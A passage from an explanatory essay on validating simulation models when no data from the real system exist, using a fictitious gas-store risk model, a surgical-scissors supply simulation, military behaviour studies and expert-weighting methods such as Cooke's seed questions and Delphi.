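Çilden and colleagues describe a fourth approach, which focuses on changes to the model. They report on GEMED, a simulation of naval warfare that combined about 90 models from three contractors. Its conceptual model document went through eight revisions in five years. The document described at least each model's states, exchanges with other models, assumptions and basic calculations.

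A separate validation team met at least once a week for roughly two years before delivery. It agreed on the features that each model should have and wrote more than 300 scenarios to demonstrate them. Scripts reran the scenarios after every software release, which showed whether a change had broken something that used to work. After a major change to a model, the team repeated all the required checks. A status table linked the results to software versions and meeting notes.

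Çilden and colleagues report that the users learned the models' limits before accepting them, and that formal acceptance went rather smoothly. They also found the progress measures time-consuming to maintain, and some participants kept straying to side issues such as details of the animation. The evidence comes from one project, and three of the four authors work for a company that took part in it. Çilden and colleagues call for more formal studies.

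The four formats make different things visible. The comparison below is a rough judgement.

| Record | Organised by | Easy to see | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent's tables | Type of check | Why the team chose a technique, and its confidence in the result | How the assumptions depend on one another |
| Claim-argument-evidence structure | Conclusion and reasons | Which conclusions fall if a piece of evidence fails | How the model came to have its present form |
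| TRACE document | Stage of modelling | Why the modellers made their choices | One weak assumption among 20 to 30 pages |
| GEMED's scenarios and status table | Model version | Which features stopped working after a change | Whether the agreed features are realistic |

A team can combine them. For a model as small as the gas store's, a table in Sargent's style with a column for sources is probably enough. A model with hundreds of assumptions would also need an argument that connects them.

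### Who decides, and what independence adds

Sargent thinks someone other than the developers should usually decide whether a model is valid, though developers frequently make that decision themselves. If the development team is not large, he would let the users decide, with the users taking part in the validation and judging each phase. For large models, which often involve several development teams, he describes independent verification and validation, in which a third party independent of the developers, the sponsor and the users decides. He also considers this helpful when a model concerns a costly or risky problem, or when the public has to accept the results.

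The third party can work alongside the developers, which Sargent prefers, or start when the model is finished. If it works alongside them, development should move to the next stage only when the current one has passed validation. A review of experience with energy models concluded that a complete independent validation of a finished model is extremely costly and slow for what it yields. If the third party arrives late, Sargent would usually have it evaluate only the checks the developers have already made, which is possible only if they kept a record of them.

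Brade distinguishes several degrees of independence. He assumes that members of the development team are highly biased, and accepts their verdicts for assessment only if they used objective techniques with clearly defined measures. A quality department in the same organisation may be less biased, but this is not guaranteed. An outside institution is more distant from the developers but relies on them for information, so the documents they provide must contain everything it needs. Brade would call its work independent only if the institution is also technically, financially and managerially independent of the developers and does not benefit from either outcome. A consultant who hopes for more work from the gas store's owner would fail this test. The validation team for GEMED was separate from the developers but included engineers from the contractors, so it was not independent by this standard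 either.

Most checks on the conceptual model of an unobservable system rely on people's judgement, which by Brade's reasoning makes independence especially valuable. An independent reviewer has no motive to approve the model and will ask the developers to explain things they take for granted. But independence does not give the reviewer any knowledge of the system. If the reviewer and the developers all learned about the alarm from the same manual, they may all miss the same mistake.

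It also costs money, so organisations need a way to decide when it is worth having. NASA developed a scheme that combines the consequences of a software error with a score for the likelihood of failure, based on factors such as time pressure and the complexity of the organisation. Brade knew of no study that had compared these scores with the number of errors reviewers later found.

### A traceability table for the gas store

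The table below records the checks on the gas store's three numbers and on the assumption that the trace uncovered. Like the store, the entries are fictitious. A full table would also have rows for the claims that the alarm and the wind are independent and that there is no other route to disaster.

| Element | Source | Check | Judged by | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas leaks 0.1 times a year | Store's log, 3 leaks in 30 years | Comparison of the log with repair invoices | Safety inspector | Accepted; no missing leaks found | Medium |
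| Alarm fails in 5% of leaks | Manufacturer's bench tests of new alarms | Face validation | Alarm technician | Not accepted; the store's alarm is twenty years old | Low |
| Wind blows towards the town 20% of the time | Ten years of readings at the store | Recalculation from the readings | Meteorologist | Accepted | High |
| Alarm fails independently of the cause of the leak | None | Trace of a leak caused by a power cut | Independent reviewer | Open; a power cut could cause the leak and silence the alarm | Low |

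The first row shows why confidence needs its own column. The log agrees with the invoices, so the inspector has no reason to reject the figure. But three leaks in 30 years are compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate between about 0.02 and 0.29 a year. A council member who saw only "accepted" might think the figure was much more precise than it is.

The fourth row, the assumption of independence, is the easiest to leave out because it entered the model when somebody multiplied the numbers, without having to look anything up. Each number had to come from somewhere, so it is natural to ask for its source. A table with only the first three rows would have a source in every row and look complete.

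The missing assumption could matter more than any error in the wind figure. Suppose that power cuts cause one leak in ten and always silence the alarm, which fails in 5% of the other leaks. The alarm then fails in

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145,

or 14.5% of all leaks. If the wind is independent, the disaster rate is 0.1 × 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.0029 a year, almost three times the model's figure. This is far too inaccurate for the insurer, but still well below the council's limit of 0.01.

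The council could previously ignore any connection between alarm failures and the wind, because even in the worst case the disaster rate was only 0.005 a year. But if the alarm fails in 14.5% of leaks and every failure coincides with a wind towards the town, the rate is 0.1 × 0.145 = 0.0145 a year, or one disaster in 69 years. The council would then have to find out whether the storms that cut the power also blow towards the town.

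To fill the gap in the fourth row, someone would have to switch the power off and see whether the alarm still sounds. Ordinary alarm tests would not fill it, however many the staff carried out, because the power is on during them.

### Theories that remain proposed

Even if every row has a source, the team has compared the model only with what people know or believe about the system. In Sargent's more detailed diagram, conceptual model validation determines whether the model's assumptions are consistent with the system theories, not whether those assumptions are correct. For a system that does not exist, the theories stay "proposed", so the team can establish only that the assumptions are consistent with them.

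A model may mix validated and proposed theories, so the record should state the status of each. Otherwise a reader may mistake a proposed theory for a validated one.

Suppose the gas store's owner plans to replace the alarm with a valve that closes automatically when a sensor detects gas. The valve hasn't been built yet, so the modellers describe it from the design documents. Five engineers approve the flowchart and an independent reviewer agrees with them, which fills every cell in the table. If all six learned how the valve works from the same design documents, their approvals rest on one source. A careful reader can discover this from the record, but can't learn from it whether the valve will close in a hard frost.

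The theory might even come from the model itself. Sargent notes that researchers can form new system theories from a simulation's results as well as from observations of the system. If the team runs the simulation, finds that the valve prevents almost all disasters and records this as a theory of the store, the next version of the model will probably match it. A source column would reveal this circularity if somebody traced the reference back to the earlier run.

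Brade holds that a validation statement is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it, and describes validation as a failed attempt at systematic falsification. By that standard, the six approvals mean that six people looked for errors using the design documents and found none. They are not evidence about how the finished valve will behave.

This status can change. Sargent recommends scheduling periodic reviews for any model that will be used for a long time. If a team had no data when it first validated a model, he recommends validating it again before each use if new data or a better understanding of the system has become available. The entry for the automatic valve should therefore read "proposed" and list the event that will prompt a review, such as the first test of the installed valve.

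## How is a model's output judged without data from the system?

Once a team has checked and programmed its conceptual model, it can run the program and look at the output. If there are no data from the system, people have to judge whether the output is accurate enough for the model's purpose, which is called subjective operational validation. At its simplest, this means showing an expert a graph and asking whether it looks right, but a team that prepares for it can learn more.

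### Why experts should write down their expectations first

A careful version has four steps:

1. People who know the system write down how the output should respond to changes in the inputs, and roughly how large it should be.
2. The team runs the model under many sets of conditions, chosen from the whole domain in which people will use it.
3. The team displays the output so that the experts can compare it with what they wrote.
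4. Wherever the two disagree, the team looks for the cause, which may be an error in the model or in the expectation.

Experts can often do the first step without data because, as Sargent and colleagues note, they often know in which direction an output should move, and frequently its general size. For example, a firefighter who has never seen a gas disaster still knows that a worse alarm cannot make disasters less frequent.

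An expert's agreement with a model's output counts for more if she predicted the output before seeing it, because people can explain almost any result afterwards. Shoaib and colleagues simulated a hospital's stock of scissors, including a version in which an outside firm cleans them and takes an unpredictable time to do so. In that version, the stock level at which the hospital must reorder falls from about 43 pairs to about 25 as the number of times each pair can be used rises. This makes sense because the hospital depends less on new deliveries. But if the level had risen, an expert could have explained that just as easily, because more reuse means that more scissors are away for cleaning. An expert who had predicted a fall beforehand could have turned out to be wrong.

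*Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* (Zagonel and Corbet, 2006) describes the same order in system dynamics, a kind of simulation that represents a system as stocks, flows and feedback between them. Modellers state the behaviour they expect, then run the simulation to see whether it occurs. The program Vensim can store statements that must hold in any sensible model and check them automatically. For the gas store, one might be "if there are no leaks, there are no disasters".

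Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, warned in 1961 against adjusting a model just to remove a mismatch. According to Coyle and Exelby (1999), in *The Validation of Commercial System Dynamics Models*, he allowed a change only if it represented the real system. A modeller who multiplied the gas store's disaster rate by a "correction factor" to match an inspector's guess would break this rule.

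### What each test can catch

A sensitivity analysis can expose an input that changes the output in the wrong direction. Suppose the programmer of the gas store model mistook the alarm's 5% chance of failing for its chance of working. The simulated disaster rate would be 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.019 a year, and raising the 5% to 10% would reduce it to 0.018. Anyone who expected a worse alarm to cause more disasters would notice the error.

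An extreme-condition test uses inputs far outside the normal range. Suppose a later version of the model adds 0.25 percentage points to the alarm's failure probability for every year of its age. The present alarm is twenty years old, so the formula gives 5%, which looks plausible. For a 500-year-old alarm it gives 125%, which is impossible. This shows that the formula has no upper limit, so the team should ask whether it is still accurate at a more realistic age, such as 40 years. Zagonel and Corbet list this test both for single equations and for the behaviour of the whole model.

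In a degenerate test, the team chooses inputs for which the model should behave in an obvious way, such as breaking down. *Correctness criteria for models' validation*, by Irobi, Andersson and Wall, gives the example of a queue with one server, which should keep growing if customers arrive faster than the server can deal with them. If the queue settles at some length instead, the program may be losing customers. In the gas store model, setting the leak rate to zero should result in no disasters.

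Many simulations use random numbers, so two runs of the same program give different results. Repeated runs show how much the results vary. If each run of the gas-store simulation covered only 1,000 years, 37% of runs would contain no disaster and 26% would contain two or more, so a single run would be almost useless. Shoaib and colleagues plotted the running average of the number of scissors used and found that it settled after about 20 runs, and they did 30. But repeated runs only reduce the uncertainty that comes from the random numbers, so if the failure rate is wrong, the average will still be wrong after a thousand runs.

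Graphs can reveal errors that don't show up in averages. Sargent (1996), in *Some Subjective Validation Methods Using Graphical Displays of Data*, considers graphs the most effective way to present data for a subjective comparison and considers tables highly ineffective. The 2016 tutorial gives an example of two queues with the same average service time but different service time distributions. Histograms of the time customers spend in the two systems look clearly different.

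The team could plot the gaps between the gas store's simulated disasters. If disasters happen at random, about 63% of the gaps should be shorter than the average of 1,000 years. If nearly all the gaps were close to 1,000 years, the simulated disasters would not be random, even though the average was right.

In a Turing test, experts receive unlabelled output from the model and from the system and try to tell which is which, so the test requires real output. An invented record of disasters at the gas store would not help, because the experts would be comparing the model with someone's imagination. Even where records exist, Coyle and Exelby think the test would probably need a double-blind procedure and a large sample, and might lead people to defend a model by its output instead of its details.

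### Kleijnen's known signs

*Validation of Models* (Kleijnen, 1999) distinguishes analysts who have no data, those who have data only on the system's output, and those who also have data on its inputs. The first group can still experiment on the simulation, and Kleijnen wants them to plan these experiments using the statistical theory of experimental design. Irobi and colleagues explain that such experiments show whether the inputs have the effects that experts expect. An effect has a positive sign if the output rises with the input. Experts know the signs of many effects, but not all.

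A team that changes one input at a time cannot see whether that input's effect depends on another input. Shoaib and colleagues varied three inputs together for hybrid scissors, which have a reusable handle and need a new blade for each operation. They simulated all eight combinations of 5 or 70 uses per handle, a handle price of £125 or £400, and a blade price of £16 or £34.

All three effects had the expected signs. More expensive blades added about £2.8 million over ten years in every case. A reader can check this by hand, because the simulated hospitals use about 156,000 blades, and an extra £18 per blade comes to £2.8 million. More expensive handles added £7.9 million if each handle lasted 5 operations but only £0.7 million if it lasted 70, since the hospital could spread the price over more operations.

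Shoaib and colleagues conclude that the price of a blade matters least of the three inputs, which is true on average over the eight combinations. But if handles last for 70 operations, the change in the blade's price matters about four times as much as the change in the handle's price. The ranking from a sensitivity analysis depends on the range the team chose for each input.

A correct sign is weak evidence for a model, because a coin toss would give the right sign for one effect half the time. A wrong sign is more informative, because it means that either the model or the expert is wrong. Irobi and colleagues report that Kleijnen and his co-authors considered strong claims of validity impossible without real data.

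### Structure and behaviour tests

Modellers in system dynamics have a longer list of tests. In 1980, Forrester and Peter Senge proposed 17, which they grouped into tests of a model's structure, its behaviour and its implications for policy. Zagonel and Corbet, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, combined these with a later list of 12 to produce a list of 24. Some of the 24 need observations of the system, for example to check whether the model reproduces past behaviour, but many need only the model and people who understand the subject.

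One structural test checks whether the units in each equation agree. At the gas store, leaks per year multiplied by two probabilities gives disasters per year. If someone replaced the second probability with the number of hours a day that the wind blows towards the town, the result would no longer be in disasters per year. Coyle and Exelby require this test and consider a model that fails it invalid, whatever other tests it passes.

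In a boundary test, modellers include more of the system's surroundings and check whether the model's behaviour or its policy recommendations change. For the gas store, they could add the staff who have to close the valve. In another test, they remove an assumption and check whether the output becomes strange. Without the wind condition, the gas-store model would produce a disaster every 200 years, even when the gas blew out over empty fields, so the condition seems to belong in the model.

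Zagonel and Corbet also separate three questions that a sensitivity analysis can answer: whether changing an input alters the numbers, the general pattern of behaviour, or the policy that the model supports. The insurer cares about the numbers, while the council cares only about the policy.

A model's structure needs its own tests because a model can behave correctly for the wrong reasons. Forrester wrote that an "endless variety of invalid components" could produce the same apparent behaviour. He therefore held that modellers must defend a model by defending its details, and Yaman Barlas, who reviewed the tests in 1996, agreed. If nobody can observe the system, modellers can compare the model's behaviour only with what people expect, so they have even more reason to examine the details.

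Modellers may not choose the most useful tests. Zagonel and Corbet cite a 2005 study by Wakeland and Hoarfrost, who compared the costs and benefits of several tests. Sensitivity analysis was popular but brought relatively little benefit at a high cost. Checks of structure, units and boundaries did better. Wakeland and Hoarfrost acknowledged that their measures were somewhat subjective and their results could vary considerably between models. Zagonel and Corbet worry that such rankings would encourage people to tick off as many tests as possible with the least effort.

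### Testing the gas store

Suppose a safety inspector writes down what she expects from the gas-store model, and the team then runs it. Her expectations and the results might look like this:

| Test | Change to the model | Inspector's expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough magnitude | None | One disaster in 300 to 3,000 years | One in 1,000 years |
| Sensitivity | Alarm fails in 10% of leaks | Twice as many disasters | Twice as many |
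| Sensitivity | Twice as many leaks, and alarm fails in 10% of them | Three times as many disasters | Four times as many |
| Extreme condition | Alarm always fails | One disaster in 50 years | One in 50 years |
| Degenerate | No leaks | No disasters | No disasters |
| Repeated runs | Ten runs of a million years | Roughly 1,000 disasters in each | Between 950 and 1,050 in each |
| Graph | Histogram of the gaps between disasters | Many short gaps and a few very long ones | As expected |

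There is one mismatch, in the third row. The inspector added the two increases, but each doubles the rate, so together they quadruple it. The mistake was hers, so the team leaves the model as it is. If she had seen the result first, she might have accepted it without noticing that she had misunderstood how the two changes combine.

The model has now passed every test. These tests could have revealed a wrong sign, a mistyped failure rate or a program that produced disasters at fixed intervals.

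### A flaw that every test misses

The traceability table left open whether the alarm fails independently of the cause of the leak. Suppose now that power cuts cause a fifth of all leaks, twice the share in the earlier calculation, and always silence the alarm, which still fails in 5% of the others. The alarm then fails in

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24,

or 24% of all leaks, and the disaster rate is

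0.1 × 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.0048,

or 4.8 in 1,000 a year. That is nearly five times the model's figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event both starts the accident and disables the protection against it.

The tests could not find this flaw because the model does not include a power supply. The team could vary the leaks, the alarm and the wind, but they had no input for cutting the power, so more runs would not have helped.

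The inspector's expectations didn't help because she was thinking of the same three conditions. She expected the disaster rate to double if the alarm failed in 10% of leaks instead of 5%, and in the model it did. At the real store, doubling the alarm's ordinary failure rate would raise its overall failure rate only from 24% to 28%, causing about 17% more disasters. She and the modellers had made the same mistake, so their agreement hid it. Forrester believed that serious defects usually show up when a model fails to perform as people would expect of the real system. That works only if their expectations don't rest on the same assumptions as the model.

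The council would still be right to tolerate the store if the wind is independent of the power cuts, but it might spend its money badly. Suppose it can buy either a better alarm, which fails half as often in ordinary leaks, or a battery that keeps the present alarm working during power cuts. According to the model, the better alarm would halve the number of disasters. In fact, the alarm would still fail in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 22% of leaks, so disasters would fall by only about 8%. The battery would cut the rate by almost 80%, to 0.001 a year, but the council would have no reason to buy one based on the model.

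A boundary test could have revealed the problem if someone had thought of adding the power supply, but thinking of that requires the same insight as tracing the conceptual model. A team that skips the trace because it plans to test the output later may never find the flaw.

### The scissors that nobody remanufactures yet

Shoaib and colleagues faced these difficulties when they estimated how the alternatives to disposable surgical scissors would change costs and carbon emissions. Their simulation contains the nine hospitals, a manufacturer, a distribution centre and a plant that remanufactures used scissors. Patients arrive at random, each operation uses a pair of scissors, and a hospital orders more when its stock runs low. Each run covers ten years.

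With disposable scissors, the simulated hospitals spend about £3.96 million in ten years and cause emissions equivalent to 130 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The alternatives compare as follows, at the highest number of uses that Shoaib and colleagues simulated:

| Alternative | Uses | Change in emissions | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remanufactured scissors in half of operations | 5 | −39% | −25% |
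| Remanufactured scissors whenever available | 5 | −55% | −41% |
| Hybrid scissors | 70 per handle | −42% | Dearer at any number of uses |
| Fully reusable scissors | 70 | −86% | −19% |

Fully reusable scissors become cheaper than disposable ones only after 45 to 50 uses.

Industry experts helped develop the model's structure, assumptions and boundaries and reviewed them repeatedly. The team also did simplified runs without randomness. Finally, experts in reprocessing and hospital supply judged the model's output and behaviour to be plausible and consistent with their experience.

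The expert review makes it less likely that the model omits a step obvious to people in the trade, such as cleaning or repair. The simplified runs are evidence that the program does what its designers intended. A reader can do a similar check on the published figures. The patient numbers for the nine hospitals add up to 38.4 operations a day, or about 140,200 in ten years, and the simulated hospitals use 140,447 pairs. The patient numbers came from a freedom of information request, so this part of the model uses real data.

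It is harder to tell what the final review established, because Shoaib and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, whether the experts wrote down their expectations beforehand, or whether they objected to anything. How far to trust such judgements depends on the experts as much as on the model. These experts also had limited experience, because most hospitals use disposable scissors and there is little first-hand data on handling the other kinds.

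Industry experts had also supplied many of the inputs, including prices, repair rates and handling times. They estimated that staff need 5 to 20 minutes to handle a reusable pair. At 50 uses, the simulated hospitals clean 1,250 to 1,300 pairs a month, which would take 260 to 271 hours at an average of 12.5 minutes each. The simulation gives about 260 hours, so an expert who finds that figure plausible may only be agreeing with the original estimate.

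The savings from remanufacturing depend heavily on an assumption listed by Shoaib and colleagues, that a remanufactured pair of scissors costs half as much as a new one. If hospitals use remanufactured scissors in half of their operations, their costs should fall to about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the present level, a saving of 25%. The simulation gives the same figure. If they use each pair five times, only one pair in five is new, and costs should fall to about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, a saving of 40%. The simulated saving is 41%. Experts who approved these results were therefore largely approving the assumed price.

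The model also assumes that every used pair of scissors reaches the remanufacturing plant. Shoaib and colleagues warn that this may overstate the benefits. If only half of the scissors came back after each use, a pair that could be used five times would be used fewer than two times on average, and the saving would drop from about 40% to about 24%. Simplified runs cannot show how many scissors hospitals would return.

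The cost result for hybrid scissors follows from the price of the blade. Most blades in the model cost £23 to £27, the same as most disposable scissors. A hospital that buys a blade for every operation would spend about as much on blades as on disposable scissors, and would also have to pay for handles, cleaning and repairs. Shoaib and colleagues calculate that a blade would have to cost about £9.20 for hybrid scissors to break even at 70 uses, but their experts put the lowest market price at £16. An earlier study had found hybrid instruments cheaper, which Shoaib and colleagues attribute to their own wider coverage of costs and use of price ranges. But at these blade prices, hybrid scissors would be more expensive under any method. A purchasing manager could check the blade price against an invoice, which would be better evidence than an expert's opinion of the simulated total.

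## How reliable are the experts who judge?

The experts who reviewed the scissors simulation found its results plausible, but people in the same industry had supplied many of its prices and handling times. The Dupuy Institute (2019), which works on combat models, objects more generally that if an expert knows enough to approve a model's results, one could skip the model and ask the expert.

Experts often know the parts of a system better than the whole. The gas store's inspector knew about leaks and alarms but needed the model to combine them correctly. If experts judge the parts better, their approval of the final figure should count for less than their approval of the inputs. The institute's other question, how anyone knows that the expert is right, is harder to answer.

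### Why experts may approve a wrong model

Experts who supplied a model's assumptions are badly placed to judge its output, which may look right to them only because it reflects their own estimates. The National Academies' *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) advises builders of military simulations to estimate parameters from published research, experiments and field studies, and to use expert judgement only as a last resort. A team that has to use expert judgement can at least ask other people to judge the results.

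Adding detail to a story can make it more believable, but never more probable. "A storm cuts the power, the alarm stays silent and the wind carries the gas into the town" is more vivid than "gas reaches the town". But the short statement covers the long one and every other way gas might reach the town, so it must be at least as probable. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge the detailed story to be more probable. An expert who considers each of five steps 80% likely, given the steps before it, may find the whole story convincing, but those estimates imply only about a 33% chance that all five will happen.

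Detail can also push the calculated number too low. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that dividing an event into steps forces modellers to name particular paths, and they will inevitably miss some. An expert who estimates how often attackers get into a company's network can draw on cases of every kind, whereas a model that lists three ways in omits any others. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same narrow step, so their combined estimates don't describe any coherent attack. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would introduce more error than a single broad estimate.

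Reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. The six reviewers of the gas store's automatic valve had all relied on the same documents, but this can happen even when reviewers have not. If safety engineers usually leave the power supply to someone else, a bigger panel of them would probably still miss the leak that starts with a power cut, though an electrician might notice it.

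Finally, nobody gets feedback on events that have not happened. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can correct her habits. The inspector has never seen a prediction about disasters at the store confirmed or refuted, and in another 30 years she probably still won't have. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the risk of human extinction as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Reviewers from other professions would not help, because they have not seen a disaster either.

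### What an approval is worth

Suppose reviewers pass 90% of sound models, meaning models that are accurate enough for their purpose, and 70% of unsound ones. Both rates are invented. If we start with 100 sound and 100 unsound models, a reviewer passes 90 of the first and 70 of the second. Of the 160 approved models, 90 are sound, so one approval raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to

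90 / (90 + 70) ≈ 56%.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. If a second reviewer judges the approved models independently, she passes 81 of the 90 sound ones and 49 of the 70 unsound ones. The probability that a model approved by both reviewers is sound is then 81 / 130, or 62%, up from 56% after the first review. If she repeats the first reviewer's verdicts, she passes all 160 and the probability stays at 56%.

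The same method gives the other entries in this table:

| Verdicts | Probability that the model is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One approval | 56% |
| Two approvals, the second copied from the first | 56% |
| Two approvals, the second copied half the time | 59% |
| Two independent approvals | 62% |
| Six independent approvals | 82% |
| One rejection | 25% |
| One approval and one independent rejection | 30% |

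The valve's six approvals would justify 82% confidence if they were independent, but perhaps little more than 56% if they are all based on the same documents. Reaching 95% would take twelve independent approvals.

A rejection is much more informative than an approval, because these reviewers reject unsound models three times as often as sound ones. One rejection outweighs four approvals. A team that reports that "experts reviewed the model" without saying who objected may therefore be leaving out its most informative evidence.

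Better reviewers help more than additional ones. If a reviewer still passed 90% of sound models but only 30% of unsound ones, her approval alone would raise the probability that a model is sound to 75%, about as much as four or five approvals from the other reviewers would. Measuring how often reviewers pass unsound models requires showing them models with known errors.

### A reviewer and three falsified estimates

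Murray and colleagues, most of whom work for the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, tried a small version of this while developing a method for calculating AI risks. They had modelled a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's data and demand money, as a series of steps, each with a probability. They chose twelve of these probabilities for one cybersecurity expert to review, but first falsified three and rewrote the reasons given for them to match.

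| Step | Team's estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting confidential files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle for the attackers |

The reviewer objected to all three, each time arguing for a change toward the original estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

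That is a lot to conclude from one reviewer and three errors. At the 95% level, catching three out of three is compatible with a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors. The team had also warned him that the scenario might contain falsified values, which presumably made him more suspicious than usual. Two of his objections were mild, and Murray and colleagues don't report what he said about the nine genuine estimates. If he also called several of those "a little high", his comments on the falsified ones would be much weaker evidence that he can detect errors.

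The test also measured agreement with the team, since nobody knows the true probabilities. The team falsified only numbers and the reasons for them. Deleting a step or hiding an assumption would have been closer to the flaw in the gas-store model.

Even so, the experiment needs few resources, is easy to repeat and, unlike an ordinary review, produces a count of the errors that the reviewer missed. It also illustrates why reviewers should see the parts of a model. The product of the three original estimates is 32%, and the product of the falsified ones is 19%. Two falsified numbers were too high and one was too low, so the errors partly cancel in the product.

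### 182 officers watch the same soldiers

In a much larger experiment, 182 US Army officers judged the behaviour of simulated soldiers. *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (Goerger, McGinnis and Darken, 2004) describes the experiment, which was part of Simon Goerger's doctoral research at the Naval Postgraduate School. The officers were lieutenants and captains on an infantry course and had experience of urban warfare. They watched the simulated soldiers on a screen as they carried out two attacks and one defence in a training village with 28 buildings.

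The officers filled in worksheets of 159 questions, adapted from the forms the army uses to assess real soldiers. Some officers believed they were watching a simulation, while others believed they were watching a display of real soldiers. Some officers could only pass or fail each action, while others graded it on a five-point or seven-point scale.

Goerger and colleagues looked for four patterns, which they called biases:

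| Pattern | Officers |
|---|---|
| Performance bias: gave no definite answer to at least 20% of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring: kept to their first verdict whatever the soldiers did next | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation bias: gave an overall verdict that did not fit their own detailed marks | 55 (30%) |
| Contrast bias: became much harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

Of the officers, 97 (53%) showed at least one of these patterns. They also disagreed with one another, even though they had trained on the same course. Goerger and colleagues classed the spread of answers as inconsistent on 50 of the 159 questions.

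Some of this "bias" may be good judgement. One officer answered only 16 questions because he felt the simulation gave him too little information. The study counts him as biased, but a team validating a model should probably listen to him. An officer whose overall verdict doesn't match his detailed marks may think that one mistake, such as leading a squad down an open street, outweighs ten things done well. Goerger and colleagues suggest letting experts give such items more weight.

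The rating scale made a large difference to the scores. For the soldiers' individual skills, the average scores on a range from 0 to 1 were 0.82 and 0.92 in the two groups that could only pass or fail the soldiers, and between 0.48 and 0.67 in the four groups that used graded scales. In the study, a score of at least 0.667 counted as a pass and a score below 0.5 as a fail, so the same simulation could pass or fail depending on the form. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a pass-or-fail form rounds each judgement up or down. If every officer thought the soldiers deserved 0.7, a graded scale would average about 0.7, but on a pass-or-fail form they would all tick "pass" and the average would be 1.

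Believing that they were watching real soldiers had no significant effect on how many officers showed a bias. Goerger and colleagues take this as support for using the army's worksheets on simulations. The result also suggests that the officers' inconsistency has little to do with computers, and that they might judge real soldiers just as inconsistently.

Goerger (2004), in *Validating computational human behavior models*, concludes that experts' biases have a statistically significant effect on the assessment. When the team removed 97 officers, more than half of its reviewers, the average score for individual skills rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and the remaining officers agreed better with an answer key. The removal also turned six of the group averages from a fail into a pass. Discarding that many reviewers after seeing their answers can therefore change the verdict, even if the team follows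 a rule. Finding unreliable reviewers in a practice session would be safer. Goerger and colleagues also recommend this, along with describing what each point on the scale means and using software that warns reviewers when their marks conflict.

### Cooke's test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. He calls these seed questions in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013). They come from the experts' field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon find out. For the gas store, a seed question might be how many of the county's gas alarms failed their last inspection.

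For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If she is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers will lie between her low and high values, half of them on each side of the middle value.

Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose an expert answers ten questions. If all the correct answers lie within her ranges, five on each side of her middle values, her score is about 0.55. If two are below her ranges and two are above them, it is about 0.10. The same proportions over 20 questions would give a score of only about 0.006, because that rate of misses is less likely to occur by chance over more questions.

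An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a score for informativeness, which is higher if the ranges are narrow. Experts whose calibration is below a threshold get no weight. Cooke weights the others in proportion to their combined scores, then applies these weights to their answers to the questions the analyst really wants to ask.

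The weights can depend heavily on a few questions. In one study with eight experts and 23 seed questions, only two experts received any weight, 77% and 23%. Leaving out one question could raise the 77% weight to 100% or lower it to 41%. Short tests can also rank experts wrongly. An overconfident expert whose 90% ranges contain only 60% of the answers has a 24% chance of scoring better on calibration than a perfectly calibrated colleague in a five-question test, and a 14% chance in a ten-question test.

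Researchers disagreed for years about whether Cooke's weights were better than a simple average of the experts' judgments. They tested the weights by calculating them from some of the seed questions and using them to predict the answers to the rest. In 2008, Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that the weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for the weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later examined 40.

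Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to his method, and he illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their weighted average is 50%. Now leave out one tail. The remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads is

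0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

This gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The same happens with every toss, because leaving out a result always favours the expert who predicted it badly.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani avoided this problem by calculating the weights from every subset of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 45 of 62 studies (73%), and their combined score was typically more than twice as high. Cooke is defending his own method, but his argument about the coin is easy to check, and the 62 studies are the strongest evidence he presents.

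But these results are evidence only about seed questions. According to Cooke, the quantities of interest usually cannot be observed in time for the decision, so in most studies nobody can check whether the best performers were also right about those quantities. The inspector might answer ten questions about alarms perfectly and know nothing about how a heavy gas spreads through a town. Seed questions can expose an overconfident expert, but they cannot make up for her lack of feedback on disasters.

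### IDEA and Delphi

Other methods try to improve the estimates by letting experts respond to one another. In the Delphi method, experts answer in several rounds, and they do so anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Between rounds, they see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own.

SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. The experts work through the following steps:

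1. Each expert studies the material alone, makes a first estimate and writes down the reasons.
2. The group discusses the estimates, above all those that differ most.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate privately and is free to keep the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

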